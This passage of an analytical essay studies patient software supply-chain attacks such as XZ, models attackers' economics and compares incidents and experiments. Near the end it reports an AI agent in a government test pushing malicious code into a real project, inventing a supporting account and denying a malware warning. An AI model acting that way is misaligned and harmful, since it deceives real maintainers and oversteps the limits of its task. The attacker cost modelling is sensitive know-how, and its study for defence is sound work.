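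Earned trust is therefore an asset that an attacker can build up and exploit. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who become credible by being useful, and described when they benefit from choosing to "cash in" on that reputation. Reviewing this work, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that exploitation typically follows a period of trust-building and destroys the trust, so an attacker can usually exploit it only once.

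### One operator with many names

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks that rely on many independent machines to check one another. One machine that poses as many can defeat the check. Unless a trusted authority certifies identities, the only direct way to tell that two strangers are distinct is to set them a task that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten. If the tests come one after another, the attacker can pass as any number, because finishing one test frees the resources for the next. If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, enough false identities can also approve an unlimited number of others.

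Maintainers differ from machines, but the comparison reveals a problem with using time as a test, since an operator can age ten personas in the same year it takes to age one. Only the operator's labour is scarce, and because projects review newcomers at different times, the operator could spread that labour out by writing a patch for one project on Monday and for another on Tuesday.

New names cost almost nothing. In the year to July 2025, the average price of passing the text-message check that many websites require for a new account was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. An account bought this way has no reputation. It would have been enough for someone like Jigar Kumar, who only had to complain, but not for someone like Jia Tan, who needed a reputation.

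### A model of the wait

Suppose an attacker keeps up a persona for T years at a cost of c dollars a year, then tries to win a prize worth V dollars, with a chance p of success. Each year of the wait, there is a risk h that somebody exposes the persona and ends the plan. The attacker also values future money less than money now, at a discount rate r that is higher for more impatient attackers.

Without any delay, the attempt would be worth p times V. If the risk of exposure is constant, the chance that the persona lasts T years is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. A dollar that arrives after T years is worth e^(−rT) dollars today. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(r+h)T), so impatience and the risk of exposure reduce the prize in exactly the same way. They reduce the upkeep too, because later payments count for less and stop if somebody exposes the persona. Adding up those payments over the whole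 wait and subtracting them from the prize gives:

Value = pV·e^(−(r+h)T) − c(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r+h)

In an invented example, an attacker seeks a $5 million prize with a 0.3 chance of success. The attacker waits 2.5 years and spends $100,000 a year on upkeep. With a yearly exposure risk of 0.10, the persona has a 78% chance of lasting until the attempt.

A patient attacker with an r of 0.05 values a dollar a year from now at 95 cents today. After the reductions, the prize is worth $1.03 million and the upkeep costs $208,000, which leaves about $822,000. An impatient attacker with an r of 1.0 values the same dollar at 37 cents. The prize is then worth $96,000 and the upkeep costs $85,000, which leaves about $11,000. The two attackers have the same budget and skill, so patience alone accounts for the difference.

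An r of 1.0 may be too high for most criminals. In *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, Mastrobuoni and Rivers used a mass pardon in Italy to estimate that offenders, on average, valued something a year away at 74% of what it would be worth to them now. That corresponds to an r of about 0.30. These were ordinary offenders weighing prison sentences, so the figure is only a rough guide to how hackers weigh income.

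| Discount rate r | Value with upkeep of $100,000 a year | Value with upkeep of $5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $822,000 | $1,021,000 |
| 0.30 | $394,000 | $544,000 |
| 1.0 | $11,000 | $92,000 |

### Real patience and cheap upkeep

Cutting the upkeep to $5,000 a year raises the value of the impatient attacker's plan from about $11,000 to about $92,000. The patient attacker gains more in dollars but already had good reason to go ahead, so cheap upkeep matters most for impatient attackers, who might otherwise not attack. Both upkeep figures are plausible, since the cost estimates for XZ imply that running Jia Tan cost between $6,000 and $120,000 a year.

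An attacker who must work on the persona full-time would drop an $11,000 plan for any quick theft worth more. If the persona takes only an hour or two a week, the attacker can carry out the theft and keep the persona going.

A patient attacker and an impatient one with cheap upkeep may look the same from outside, because each runs a persona that behaves well for years. They differ in what they do when a quicker opportunity appears. Suppose that after six months either could make an attempt with a 5% chance of winning the $5 million. With upkeep at $5,000, the early attempt is worth about $142,000 to the impatient attacker, more than the $92,000 from waiting. It is worth about $230,000 to the patient attacker, less than the $1,021,000 from waiting. In this example, only an attacker with an r below about 0.8 would turn down the early attempt.

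A long-lived persona is therefore weak evidence of patience. It would be stronger evidence if the attacker had passed up a good opportunity they were ready to use. Jia Tan's months of unused access may not count, because the backdoor may not have been finished.

Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, propose scoring open-source contributors on their security record, adjusted for how long they have been active. They concede that no reputation system works against someone who builds trust on purpose, but offer the common reassurance that such attacks are costly. For XZ, the middle estimate of the persona's cost was $25,000 a year. The rest of the burden was waiting, which matters only to an impatient attacker. Kalu and colleagues reason that, under their scheme, Jia Tan would have had a low reputation on arriving in October 2021, with a new account and little public history. By 2024,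 time and honest work had largely removed both warning signs.

### Several personas at once

If personas are cheap to maintain, an attacker can run several in different projects and attack through whichever gets furthest. In the invented example, one persona has a 23% chance of lasting 2.5 years and then succeeding. With ten personas whose outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%.

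Suppose there is only one $5 million prize, however many personas reach it. For the impatient attacker, ten personas at $5,000 a year each are worth about $339,000. At $100,000 a year each, the attacker would lose about $469,000. A wealthy and patient organisation could afford the more expensive personas, but an impatient group could run ten only if each cost very little. AI agents that did most of the routine work would lower that cost, and Kalu and colleagues note that a single operator may already run several agents.

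The 93% figure depends on the personas failing independently. Personas with the same operator may share writing habits, email providers or working hours, so investigators who expose one may find the others. In the worst case, exposing any one of them exposes all ten. The chance that the whole group survives 2.5 years is then 8%, compared with 78% for a single persona. The impatient attacker's $339,000 falls to about $8,000, which is less than a single persona is worth. Keeping the personas separate takes labour, which raises the upkeep again.

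### When to use access already won

An attacker who has gained access must still decide when to use it. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) posed this problem for double agents, broken codes and other secrets that a government may lose by using them. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted the model to hidden ways into a computer system. It describes each one by its Stealth, the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its Persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker waits.

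They illustrate the choice with a die. Each year's roll sets the stakes, and the attacker decides whether they are high enough to risk losing the access. They assume that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today and that using the access halves its chance of surviving. The best policy is to use the access on any roll if Persistence is 10%, and to wait for a 4 or higher if Persistence is 100%. If the payoffs instead double with each number on the die (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32), their formula raises that threshold to 5.

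Waiting benefits an attacker when unused access is likely to keep working, when using it is likely to reveal it, and when rare occasions are worth far more than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev contrast such attackers with criminals who exploit stolen card numbers. Their stakes hardly change, so these criminals should use their access immediately.

Jia Tan's position fits the case for waiting fairly well. A maintainer who seemed honest could expect to keep the job for years, but would lose it if a backdoor were discovered. A new stable Linux release, which many servers would then run, offered a much better opportunity than an ordinary month. These releases followed a published schedule, so the attacker could plan for one instead of waiting for luck.

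### Where the model can go wrong

The least realistic assumption is that the risk of exposure is the same every year. Investigators have little to find while a persona has done nothing malicious. By Przymus and Durieux's dates, Jia Tan's code could have exposed the operation only in its last ten weeks. When the risk varies, an attacker has to add it up over the whole period.

Moving the risk to the end makes little difference if the total stays the same. The value of the patient attacker's plan falls from $822,000 to about $796,000, because a late failure wastes all the upkeep. Underestimating the risk of the attempt itself matters much more. If the chance of success is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the patient attacker's plan is worth $135,000. The impatient attacker loses $53,000 with expensive upkeep but still gains $28,000 with cheap upkeep.

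The target may also change during the wait, as it did when systemd's developers decided to stop loading liblzma. If such changes added a yearly risk of 0.10 that the plan would fail, its value to the patient attacker would fall from $822,000 to about $617,000, and the impatient attacker's $11,000 gain would become a small loss. This estimate may overstate the damage, since an attacker who loses one target still has a trusted persona and may find another use for it.

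The formula also omits the cost of building the backdoor. If the impatient attacker paid the middle XZ estimate of $150,000 just before the attempt, their $11,000 would shrink to about $1,000. An attacker who can neither write a backdoor nor pay for one has a much lower chance of success, however cheap the persona is. In the formula, the attacker commits to the full 2.5 years, but a real attacker can review the plan every few months and abandon it if the maintainer seems suspicious, which makes starting less risky.

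During a long operation, staff may leave or leak the secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates from three exposed scandals that each person who knows a secret has a chance of between 4 in a million and 2.5 in 10,000 of leaking it each year. At the higher rate, a team of three has about a 0.2% chance of a leak in 2.5 years, compared with 42% for 1,000 people, the size of RAND's OC5 operation. Grimes chose assumptions that favour the conspirators, so the true rates may be higher.

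### Which numbers are missing

Leaks from inside are only part of h, since outsiders can also expose a persona, as Freund did. The nearest long-run data on discovery by outsiders concern software flaws. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They found that exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. Those results suggest a yearly risk between about 0.06 and 0.14, a range that includes the invented 0.10. But they predate AI tools that search for flaws, and they don't include the risk that an attacker will expose a persona by making a mistake during two years of email.

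The other quantities are harder to estimate. Nobody has measured r for a hacking group or a state agency, and a contractor's r may depend mostly on how often its client demands results. The chance of success is unknown because investigators can count only the personas they catch, not those that gave up or are still waiting. The prize depends on whose servers the attacker wants to enter and why, which nobody outside the XZ operation knows. Public records can narrow down only upkeep, and even for XZ the highest estimate is twenty times the lowest.

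## Compared incidents: slow infiltration and quick credential theft

Other attacks, whose duration and in some cases perpetrators are known, suggest that patience does not depend only on money and staff. If it did, states would run the slow operations and small groups the quick ones. The attacks on event-stream, a JavaScript library, in 2018 and on the software company SolarWinds in 2019 and 2020 fit that pattern, but North Korean hackers carried out the attack on axios, another JavaScript package, in about two weeks.

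### event-stream: a month or two of help

event-stream makes it easier for programs to handle continuous flows of data. Its creator had written more than 450 packages, and in 2018 he accepted an offer of help from a stranger called right9ctrl. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, date the approach to between 5 August and 4 September. right9ctrl offered to add a feature that a user had asked about three years earlier. The creator agreed and gave the stranger commit access, along with the right to publish new versions on npm, the public store from which developers download JavaScript packages.

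right9ctrl made six harmless commits and then, on 9 September, added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which supplied the promised feature. event-stream was set to accept newer versions of it automatically. The version that came out on 5 October contained malicious code. right9ctrl also removed the dependency from event-stream's next major version, so a developer who read only the newest code would not have found it, while projects still using the older version downloaded it anyway.

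The malicious code in event-stream, like the XZ backdoor, was hidden in a file that looked like test data. The file was encrypted, and the key was the short description of a Bitcoin wallet called Copay, so the code did nothing unless Copay's developers were building their app. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that the code then copied the private keys of customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

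The attacker had used an outdated encryption function, which produced an odd warning in an unrelated tool. A developer reported the warning on 29 October, someone else suspected an attack on 20 November, and npm removed the package six days later. As with XZ, the discovery began when a programmer noticed a puzzling side effect.

The target suggests a criminal who wanted money. Arvanitis and colleagues thought the attacker knew Copay's inner workings very well, so the operation took skill. But it took little patience, because the package's owner handed over control almost at once.

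### SolarWinds: a theft followed by a year of preparation

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders used stolen credentials to enter SolarWinds' private network in January 2019, according to a US financial regulator's complaint summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). The company had at first dated the attack to September 2019. Duo's *Attackers Focused on SolarWinds Network as Early as January 2019* reports that SolarWinds' chief executive later described the January activity as early reconnaissance.

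According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the intruders seem to have used the October 2019 release of Orion to test whether they could insert code. From 20 February 2020, a program hidden in the company's build system added a backdoor to Orion. Nearly 18,000 customers downloaded the compromised software.

In June the intruders, still undetected, removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems. The company learned of the attack on 12 December. It had already investigated problems reported by two customers, one of them with help from two outside security firms, but had not found the cause. It now thinks both problems were related to the attack. The US government blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

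This attacker stole credentials without inventing a volunteer persona or earning anyone's trust, yet still waited 13 months between the first entry and the backdoor. It may have gathered useful intelligence during some of that time, in which case it gave up less by waiting than Jia Tan did.

### axios: two weeks of preparation, three hours of use

JavaScript programs use axios to fetch data over the internet. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces an account by Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios. In mid-March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing copy of the company's online workspace, with fake staff profiles. During a video meeting that followed, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date and installed the program it offered. The program gave the attackers control of his machine and access to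 his npm credentials.

The attackers published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. By about 01:00 people were reporting it on the project's page. The attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports, but another axios developer told users about the deletions and contacted npm. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, less than three hours after the first one appeared.

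Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea. *Google links Axios npm supply chain attack to North Korea-linked APT UNC1069* (Paganini, 2026) describes the group as financially motivated and active since at least 2018.

### Ten operations compared

The table adds seven other operations, including one that failed and a continuing programme. They are ordered by the time from first contact to harmful code, where that is known.

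| Operation | First contact to harmful code | How the attacker got in | Harmful code to discovery | Likely actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadyPanda, browser extensions (2018–2025) | 5 to 6 years | Ran working extensions, then changed them | Over a year | Unknown, with a record of fraud |
| SolarWinds (2019–2020) | 13 months | Stole credentials | About 10 months | Russian intelligence |
| Essential Plugin, website add-ons (2025–2026) | Under a year | Bought the business | About 8 months | Unknown buyer, for profit |
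| Drift, cryptocurrency exchange (2025–2026) | Up to 6 months | Posed as a trading firm | When the money went | North Korea |
| tj-actions, build tool (2024–2025) | About 4 months | Stole an access token | A few days at most | Unknown |
| event-stream (2018) | 1 to 2 months | Offered to help | 46 days | Probably criminal |
| axios (2026) | About 2 weeks | Tricked the maintainer and stole credentials | About 40 minutes | North Korea |
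| Virtualizor, web-hosting software (2026) | Unknown | Hijacked internet routing | Hijack lasted almost 33 hours | Unknown |
| North Korean IT workers (continuing) | Varies | Got jobs under false identities | Varies | North Korea |
| OpenJS approach (2024) | None known | Asked to become maintainer | Refused before access | Unknown |

The times are less exact than they look. The attack on tj-actions, a component that many projects run in their automated software builds, at first seemed quick. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), a US government notice from 18 March, warned that the attack had exposed passwords and access keys. Unit 42 (2025), a team of security researchers, then traced the attack to November 2024 and to a different project, SpotBugs.

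According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise*, the attacker stole a SpotBugs maintainer's access token on 6 December and used it on 11 March. The 95-day gap may have been deliberate patience, but it would look the same if the attacker had been busy elsewhere or had not yet realised what the token gave access to.

### Rich attackers in a hurry

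North Korea appears in the table three times, with very different timescales. Its hackers spent about six months on the theft from the exchange Drift. According to Drift's account, reported by the security news site The Hacker News (2026), people posing as a trading company met its contributors at conferences in several countries from the autumn of 2025. They were technically fluent and had verifiable work histories, and the exchange says they were intermediaries, not North Koreans. They discussed trading strategies for months and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. On 1 April 2026 the attackers took $285 million. The exchange suspects that they got in through a code repository or a test version of an app that the supposed trading company had shared with contributors.

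Drift attributes the theft to North Korea with medium confidence, partly because it traced money used to prepare the operation to the people behind an earlier $53 million theft. The security company CrowdStrike says the group usually makes smaller thefts at a steady pace, apparently to provide the government with regular income. The group could still wait half a year for a theft large enough to justify the delay.

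The axios attackers were also sponsored by North Korea, and they took two weeks. Other North Korean operations rely on volume. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes one from November 2026. The country also places thousands of skilled workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They earn wages, and some steal data or install malware. In the economic model of a persona, their upkeep cost is negative because their employers pay them while they wait. Even so, researchers at Flare and IBM found that these workers never keep one job or persona for long, since they expect to quit or be dismissed.

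A state with plenty of staff doesn't always run patient operations. The North Korean groups probably differ in budget and orders, so the country's name is a crude measure of what any one team can spend. But an analyst could not have predicted from the sponsor alone whether an attack would take weeks or months.

### Patient attackers with small means

The opposite case is harder to find. The best candidate looks like ShadyPanda, the security company Koi's name for whoever ran a set of Chrome and Edge extensions. Three of the extensions had been in the browsers' stores since 2018 or 2019 and worked as advertised. Google had featured and verified one of them, Clean Master. In mid-2024, an update turned all three and two other extensions into a backdoor that fetched new instructions every hour on about 300,000 users' machines.

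The attack seems less deliberate than the long game Koi describes, in which the attacker built trust first and struck later. The earliest abuse in Koi's chronology is from 2023, when ShadyPanda published 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions that secretly earned commissions on people's shopping. In early 2024 it tried redirecting web searches, but these extensions were being reported and removed within weeks or months. It made its older extensions malicious only after that. An operator who had planned this since 2018 would probably not have needed to spend 2023 learning that users trust established extensions. It seems more likely that the operator already had some popular extensions, or acquired them, and decided to exploit them when quicker schemes failed, so the deliberate part of the wait may have been a few months.

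Koi also sells software that monitors extensions after installation, so it has a commercial reason to stress this kind of threat. Nothing public shows how many people or how much money the operation needed.

Essential Plugin is better evidence, though the wait was shorter. It was a family of more than 30 add-ons for WordPress, the website software, and had 400,000 installations. anchor.host reports that the business's revenue had fallen by 35–45% by late 2024, when one of its founders put it up for sale. A buyer known only as "Kris", with a background in search-engine marketing and cryptocurrency, took it over. According to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026), the buyer paid a six-figure sum, and their first commit was a backdoor. The backdoor did nothing for eight months, then began inserting hidden spam into the websites in April 2026.

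The buyer paid for an already trusted business instead of spending years earning trust, and then waited eight months, longer than the Drift attackers did. The price was probably within the range estimated for the XZ operation, and nobody has suggested that a state was involved. However, the business also sold premium versions of its add-ons, so the buyer may have had an income while waiting.

The evidence for treating patience separately from resources is stronger for well-resourced attackers, some of whom hurried, than for attackers with small means. At least one apparently modest attacker waited most of a year, but no case here clearly shows a person or group with small means waiting several years under cover, as somebody did at XZ. Ten selected cases are also too few to measure how strongly patience correlates with resources, particularly when most of the budgets are unknown.

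### The case for stealing an account

A more serious objection is that hardly any attackers need to be patient. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in both the XZ case and Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected JavaScript packages, came from developer accounts that people already trusted. Jia Tan spent about eighteen months gaining the power to publish releases. The axios attackers, using a much more common kind of attack, gained it in two weeks, most of which they spent preparing a convincing meeting.

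Some attacks don't require access to anyone's account. In November 2026, attackers abused the automated release process of the software project Ethersphere to publish versions that stole cryptocurrency wallet keys (The Hacker News, *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware*, 2026). Three months earlier, an attacker diverted internet traffic meant for the maker of Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates. The diversion lasted almost 33 hours, over a weekend (Cimpanu, *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates*, 2026).

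This objection is right about thieves. Someone who copies a password or wallet key in the first hour can use it after the malicious version is gone, so staying longer adds little. Most organisations should therefore worry about stolen credentials before long infiltrations like Jia Tan's. Patience could still be a separate capability, even if few attackers have reason to use it.

### What waiting buys

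An attacker who wants to stay hidden has more to gain from waiting, because a trusted maintainer can reassure users who notice something wrong. The axios attackers could only delete users' reports, which alarmed a developer who knew the project. When XZ users saw Valgrind errors, they asked Jia Tan about them, and he could explain them away. A thief with Jia Tan's password could have published the same release but would have struggled to answer Collin's questions about it.

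A stolen account also has a rightful owner, who may notice unfamiliar activity or change the password. The SpotBugs token still worked after 95 days, but its owner could have cancelled it at any time before then. The Jia Tan account had no owner other than the attacker, so security tools that look for unusual logins would also have had nothing to find.

Waiting also lets a trusted maintainer choose when to attack. The SolarWinds intruders, who began with stolen credentials, had a similar choice. To keep that choice, they had to stay hidden inside a company's network for over a year, which takes considerable skill. Jia Tan worked in public and had to hide only his intentions until he added the backdoor's files, five weeks before the disclosure. In this respect, patience can replace some technical skill.

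Attackers can sometimes get each of these advantages without spending years on it. right9ctrl became a legitimate maintainer in weeks, and "Kris" bought the same position. Patience matters most when the owner won't sell, checks a newcomer's work for a long time, and controls software that the attacker wants to use quietly on many machines.

### Attempts that resembled XZ

On 15 April 2024, about two weeks after Freund's disclosure, two open-source foundations warned that the XZ attack might not be the only one of its kind. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails sent to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names, with overlapping addresses. They urged the foundation to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical flaws, and to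 make the sender or senders maintainers. The OpenJS Foundation gave none of them access. It saw a similar pattern in two projects that it did not host, and told the projects' leaders and the US government.

Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs for maintainers, including friendly but persistent requests for control, support from other unknown accounts, false urgency, and messages that make a maintainer feel inadequate. Kumar and Ens match most of these signs, but Jia Tan matches far fewer, at least before 2024, because he did useful work and let others complain.

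The people who wrote to OpenJS had done little for the project. They used the same kind of pressure as at XZ, whether or not they were copying it, but without the two years of patches that made Jia Tan a believable candidate for maintainer. Their emails are evidence that strangers try to gain control of important projects, but not that they are patient.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no second public case of a persona that spent years becoming a maintainer and then planted a backdoor. The closest later attempt came in a British government security test, where an AI agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real project and used a second account to vouch for it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused the code.

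### Which cases are missing

Every successful attack in the table was eventually noticed, and slow, quiet operations are the least likely to be noticed. Nobody knows the true numbers, but suppose that attackers begin ten quick and ten slow operations in a year, and that defenders find all of the quick ones but only two of the slow ones. Slow operations would then be a sixth of the known cases but half of the real total.

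The SolarWinds attack nearly went undetected. The intruders had removed their backdoor from the company's systems six months before the company learned of the attack, and two investigations had failed to find it. The XZ backdoor might also have gone undetected without Freund's luck. The small number of known cases therefore does not show that patient attacks are rare.

Failed attempts are missing too, because a maintainer who ignores a pushy stranger has little reason to tell anyone, and an attacker who gives up before planting malicious code looks like a volunteer who lost interest.

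The lack of known cases is a little more informative about attackers with few resources. Their code would often be cruder than a state agency's and so easier to catch. If many of them were spending years inside open-source projects, one or two would probably have come to light by now. No clear case has, which is mild evidence that few of them try this, or that they usually give up before they have anything to hide.

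## Experiments: malicious contributions and AI-run personas

Known attacks reveal little about how often reviewers notice harmful code. In 2020, two researchers tested this by sending harmful code to Linux kernel developers. In 2026, during a British government test, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project. Nobody had planned the attempt, but it showed how little human work a deceptive contributor now needs.

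### The hypocrite commits

Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and his supervisor Kangjie Lu wanted to know whether a stranger could plant a security flaw in the kernel while appearing to fix something. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, calls such a patch a "hypocrite commit". It repairs a minor fault but also supplies the last missing condition for a serious one. For example, a use-after-free flaw occurs when a program releases memory and then uses it again. If the kernel already releases the memory, a patch can complete the flaw by adding an error message that reads that memory afterwards.

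The researchers' search programs reported 5,578 places where part of such a flaw already existed. They read 100 reports of each of two kinds and chose three places to patch. One researcher did all of this in a week. Each patch changed fewer than five lines. They planned to email the patches under false names, wait for a maintainer to approve one, then immediately point out the flaw and provide a correct version.

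In the abstract they announced in November 2020, Wu and Lu said they had introduced several exploitable flaws. Some news reports, including PortSwigger's *University of Minnesota banned from Linux kernel contributions*, repeated the claim that maintainers had accepted them. The mailing list contradicts this. In *Retour sur l’affaire des « patchs hypocrites » de l’Université du Minnesota*, gouttegd (2022) traced the five patches the researchers eventually admitted sending.

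| Date in 2020 | Sender's name | Stated purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | None |
| 9 August | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | Rejected the next day, because the problem did not exist |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Fix a count of how many users an object has | Rejected the same day, because the fix was wrong |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Log a message after an error | Accepted a week later |
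| 21 August | James Bond | Fix a similar count | A developer suggested a better approach, and the sender said the patch was unnecessary |

According to an LWN article that destinyland quotes in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, one of the five patches was an ordinary repair that the researchers sent from the wrong account. In another, they tried to plant a flaw but made an error that left the patch harmless. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though they did not always object to the bug itself.

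The patch that a maintainer accepted into his development branch was the failed attempt. Wu and Lu (2020) had told critics in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that maintainers had agreed not to go ahead with any of the study's three patches, so this safeguard seems not to have worked. Only the researchers' mistake kept a new flaw out of the kernel.

Three rejections are weak evidence that the kernel's reviewers can stop such patches. Even if maintainers accepted 63% of them, they would reject three in a row about one time in twenty. A maintainer may also reject a patch for some other reason without noticing the danger, and the sender can then try again somewhere else.

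Wu and Lu also used a larger set of data from the kernel's history, comparing use-after-free flaws that reviewers stopped between 2015 and 2020 with those that got through and were found later. Reviewers caught 56.6% of a baseline group, but only 19.4% of the flaws that depended on two parts of the kernel running at the same time. Wu and Lu treat these rates as upper limits because some flaws that got through are still undiscovered. But the true rates could be higher, because reviewers may also have stopped flaws without recording them, as they did when they rejected Wu and Lu's patches on other grounds.

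### Consent and the clean-up

The kernel developers had not agreed to take part in the study. Wu and Lu consulted their university's ethics board only after people objected to the abstract, and the board decided the work was not research on human subjects. Wheeler (2021) disagreed in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, calling it an experiment on people without their consent. Wu and Lu conceded that they had wasted maintainers' time.

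Not everyone thought the breach was serious. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a reader called epa compared the study to the fake phishing emails that his employer sends to test its staff. Another, amacater, replied that a senior person approves such tests and that employees have normally accepted monitoring as a condition of their job. Nobody in charge of the kernel had approved the study. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April, writing that they should have sought approval from the community's leaders beforehand.

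By then, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, had banned contributions from the entire university. Another student in Lu's group had sent some poor patches in good faith, to fix problems reported by an experimental bug-finding tool, but Kroah-Hartman thought they were part of the same experiment. The ban could not have prevented the original study, because Wu and Lu had used email addresses with no connection to the university.

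The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board organised a review of the university's earlier work. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel. Still, 85 developers had to help check the honest patches. By gouttegd's count, they checked 442 patches that maintainers had accepted over the years and found 364 correct. Of the other 78, 39 still needed fixing, 27 had already been fixed or removed, and 12 affected code no longer in the kernel.

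About 18% of the accepted patches were therefore faulty, although the contributors weren't trying to hide anything. This is better evidence than three rejections about whether bad code can get past review. It doesn't measure the share of faulty patches that reviewers miss, because nobody counted the faulty ones they refused, and many of the faults may have had nothing to do with security.

### What a stranger's patches cannot test

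Wu and Lu assumed that the attacker was not a maintainer and could submit only small changes. Jia Tan started in that position but became a maintainer before adding the malicious files, so no reviewer had to approve them.

"James Bond" and "George Acosta" had no history with the project, so the study can't show whether maintainers would have been more lenient with someone they had worked with for two years. The XZ case suggests they might, since Red Hat's developers reported Valgrind errors to Jia Tan and accepted his explanation. To test this properly, researchers would have to deceive volunteers for months, and the objections raised against the Minnesota study would be much stronger.

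### An AI agent invents a supporter

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents were supposed to break into a simulated company network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI had run this exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

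The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. The agent searched the internet for words from the exercise and found a real but unrelated software project with a matching name. The agent acted as if a malicious version of the project's software would reach a machine inside the simulated network. It opened a pull request, GitHub's term for a proposed change, that combined a working bug fix with malicious code. It also emailed two developers under invented names.

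Somebody then warned on the project's page that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to say that an independent user had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, while The Hacker News credits the bystander who read it and posted the warning. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only people's vigilance had stopped them.

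### The conditions of the test

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. These settings are not available to the public. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not surprised that agents with this much freedom attacked real targets.

In some runs AISI also gave the agent the wrong instructions by mistake, which made the task look impossible to the agent within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that a model with alignment training would not need that instruction. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, a reader of Schneier quotes the published prompt's instruction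 not to give up if the first approach failed. Schneier thinks the models found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them.

It is also unclear whether the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. This matters a great deal for judging the model's behaviour, but less for judging what an attacker could do with it. An attacker with a similar model without filters could instruct it to deceive a maintainer, and would probably choose a more sensible target.

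The counts are a poor basis for comparing the two models. Mythos 5 was in 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, but The Hacker News points out that AISI has not shown that they worked under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents reused those accounts.

### The same pattern in 34 hours

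The agent offered useful code, invented a supporter and kept pressing a maintainer who had doubts, all of which also happened at XZ. But it needed hardly any human labour, since nobody at AISI wrote its code or messages. At XZ, running the main persona probably cost between $6,000 and $120,000 a year, mostly for an engineer's time. An AI agent still costs money to run. The same reader of Schneier's blog notes that the misbehaving Mythos 5 runs failed to solve the exercise partly because they ran out of tokens, the units of text that count towards a model's budget.

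The agent moved far faster than Jia Tan, who took more than a year to gain the power to publish releases. The closest it came to patience was planning to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the two comments would not look coordinated, according to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces.

The agent also had no reputation to draw on. When people challenged its code, it could only deny the accusation and introduce another unknown persona who agreed with it. It considered switching to a new identity, and would have lost almost nothing by doing so because nobody trusted the first one. Jia Tan, by contrast, had two years of good work behind him. The AISI incident is therefore good evidence that software can perform the social part of an attack with few resources, but not that it can earn a maintainer's trust.

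### AI contributors in ordinary projects

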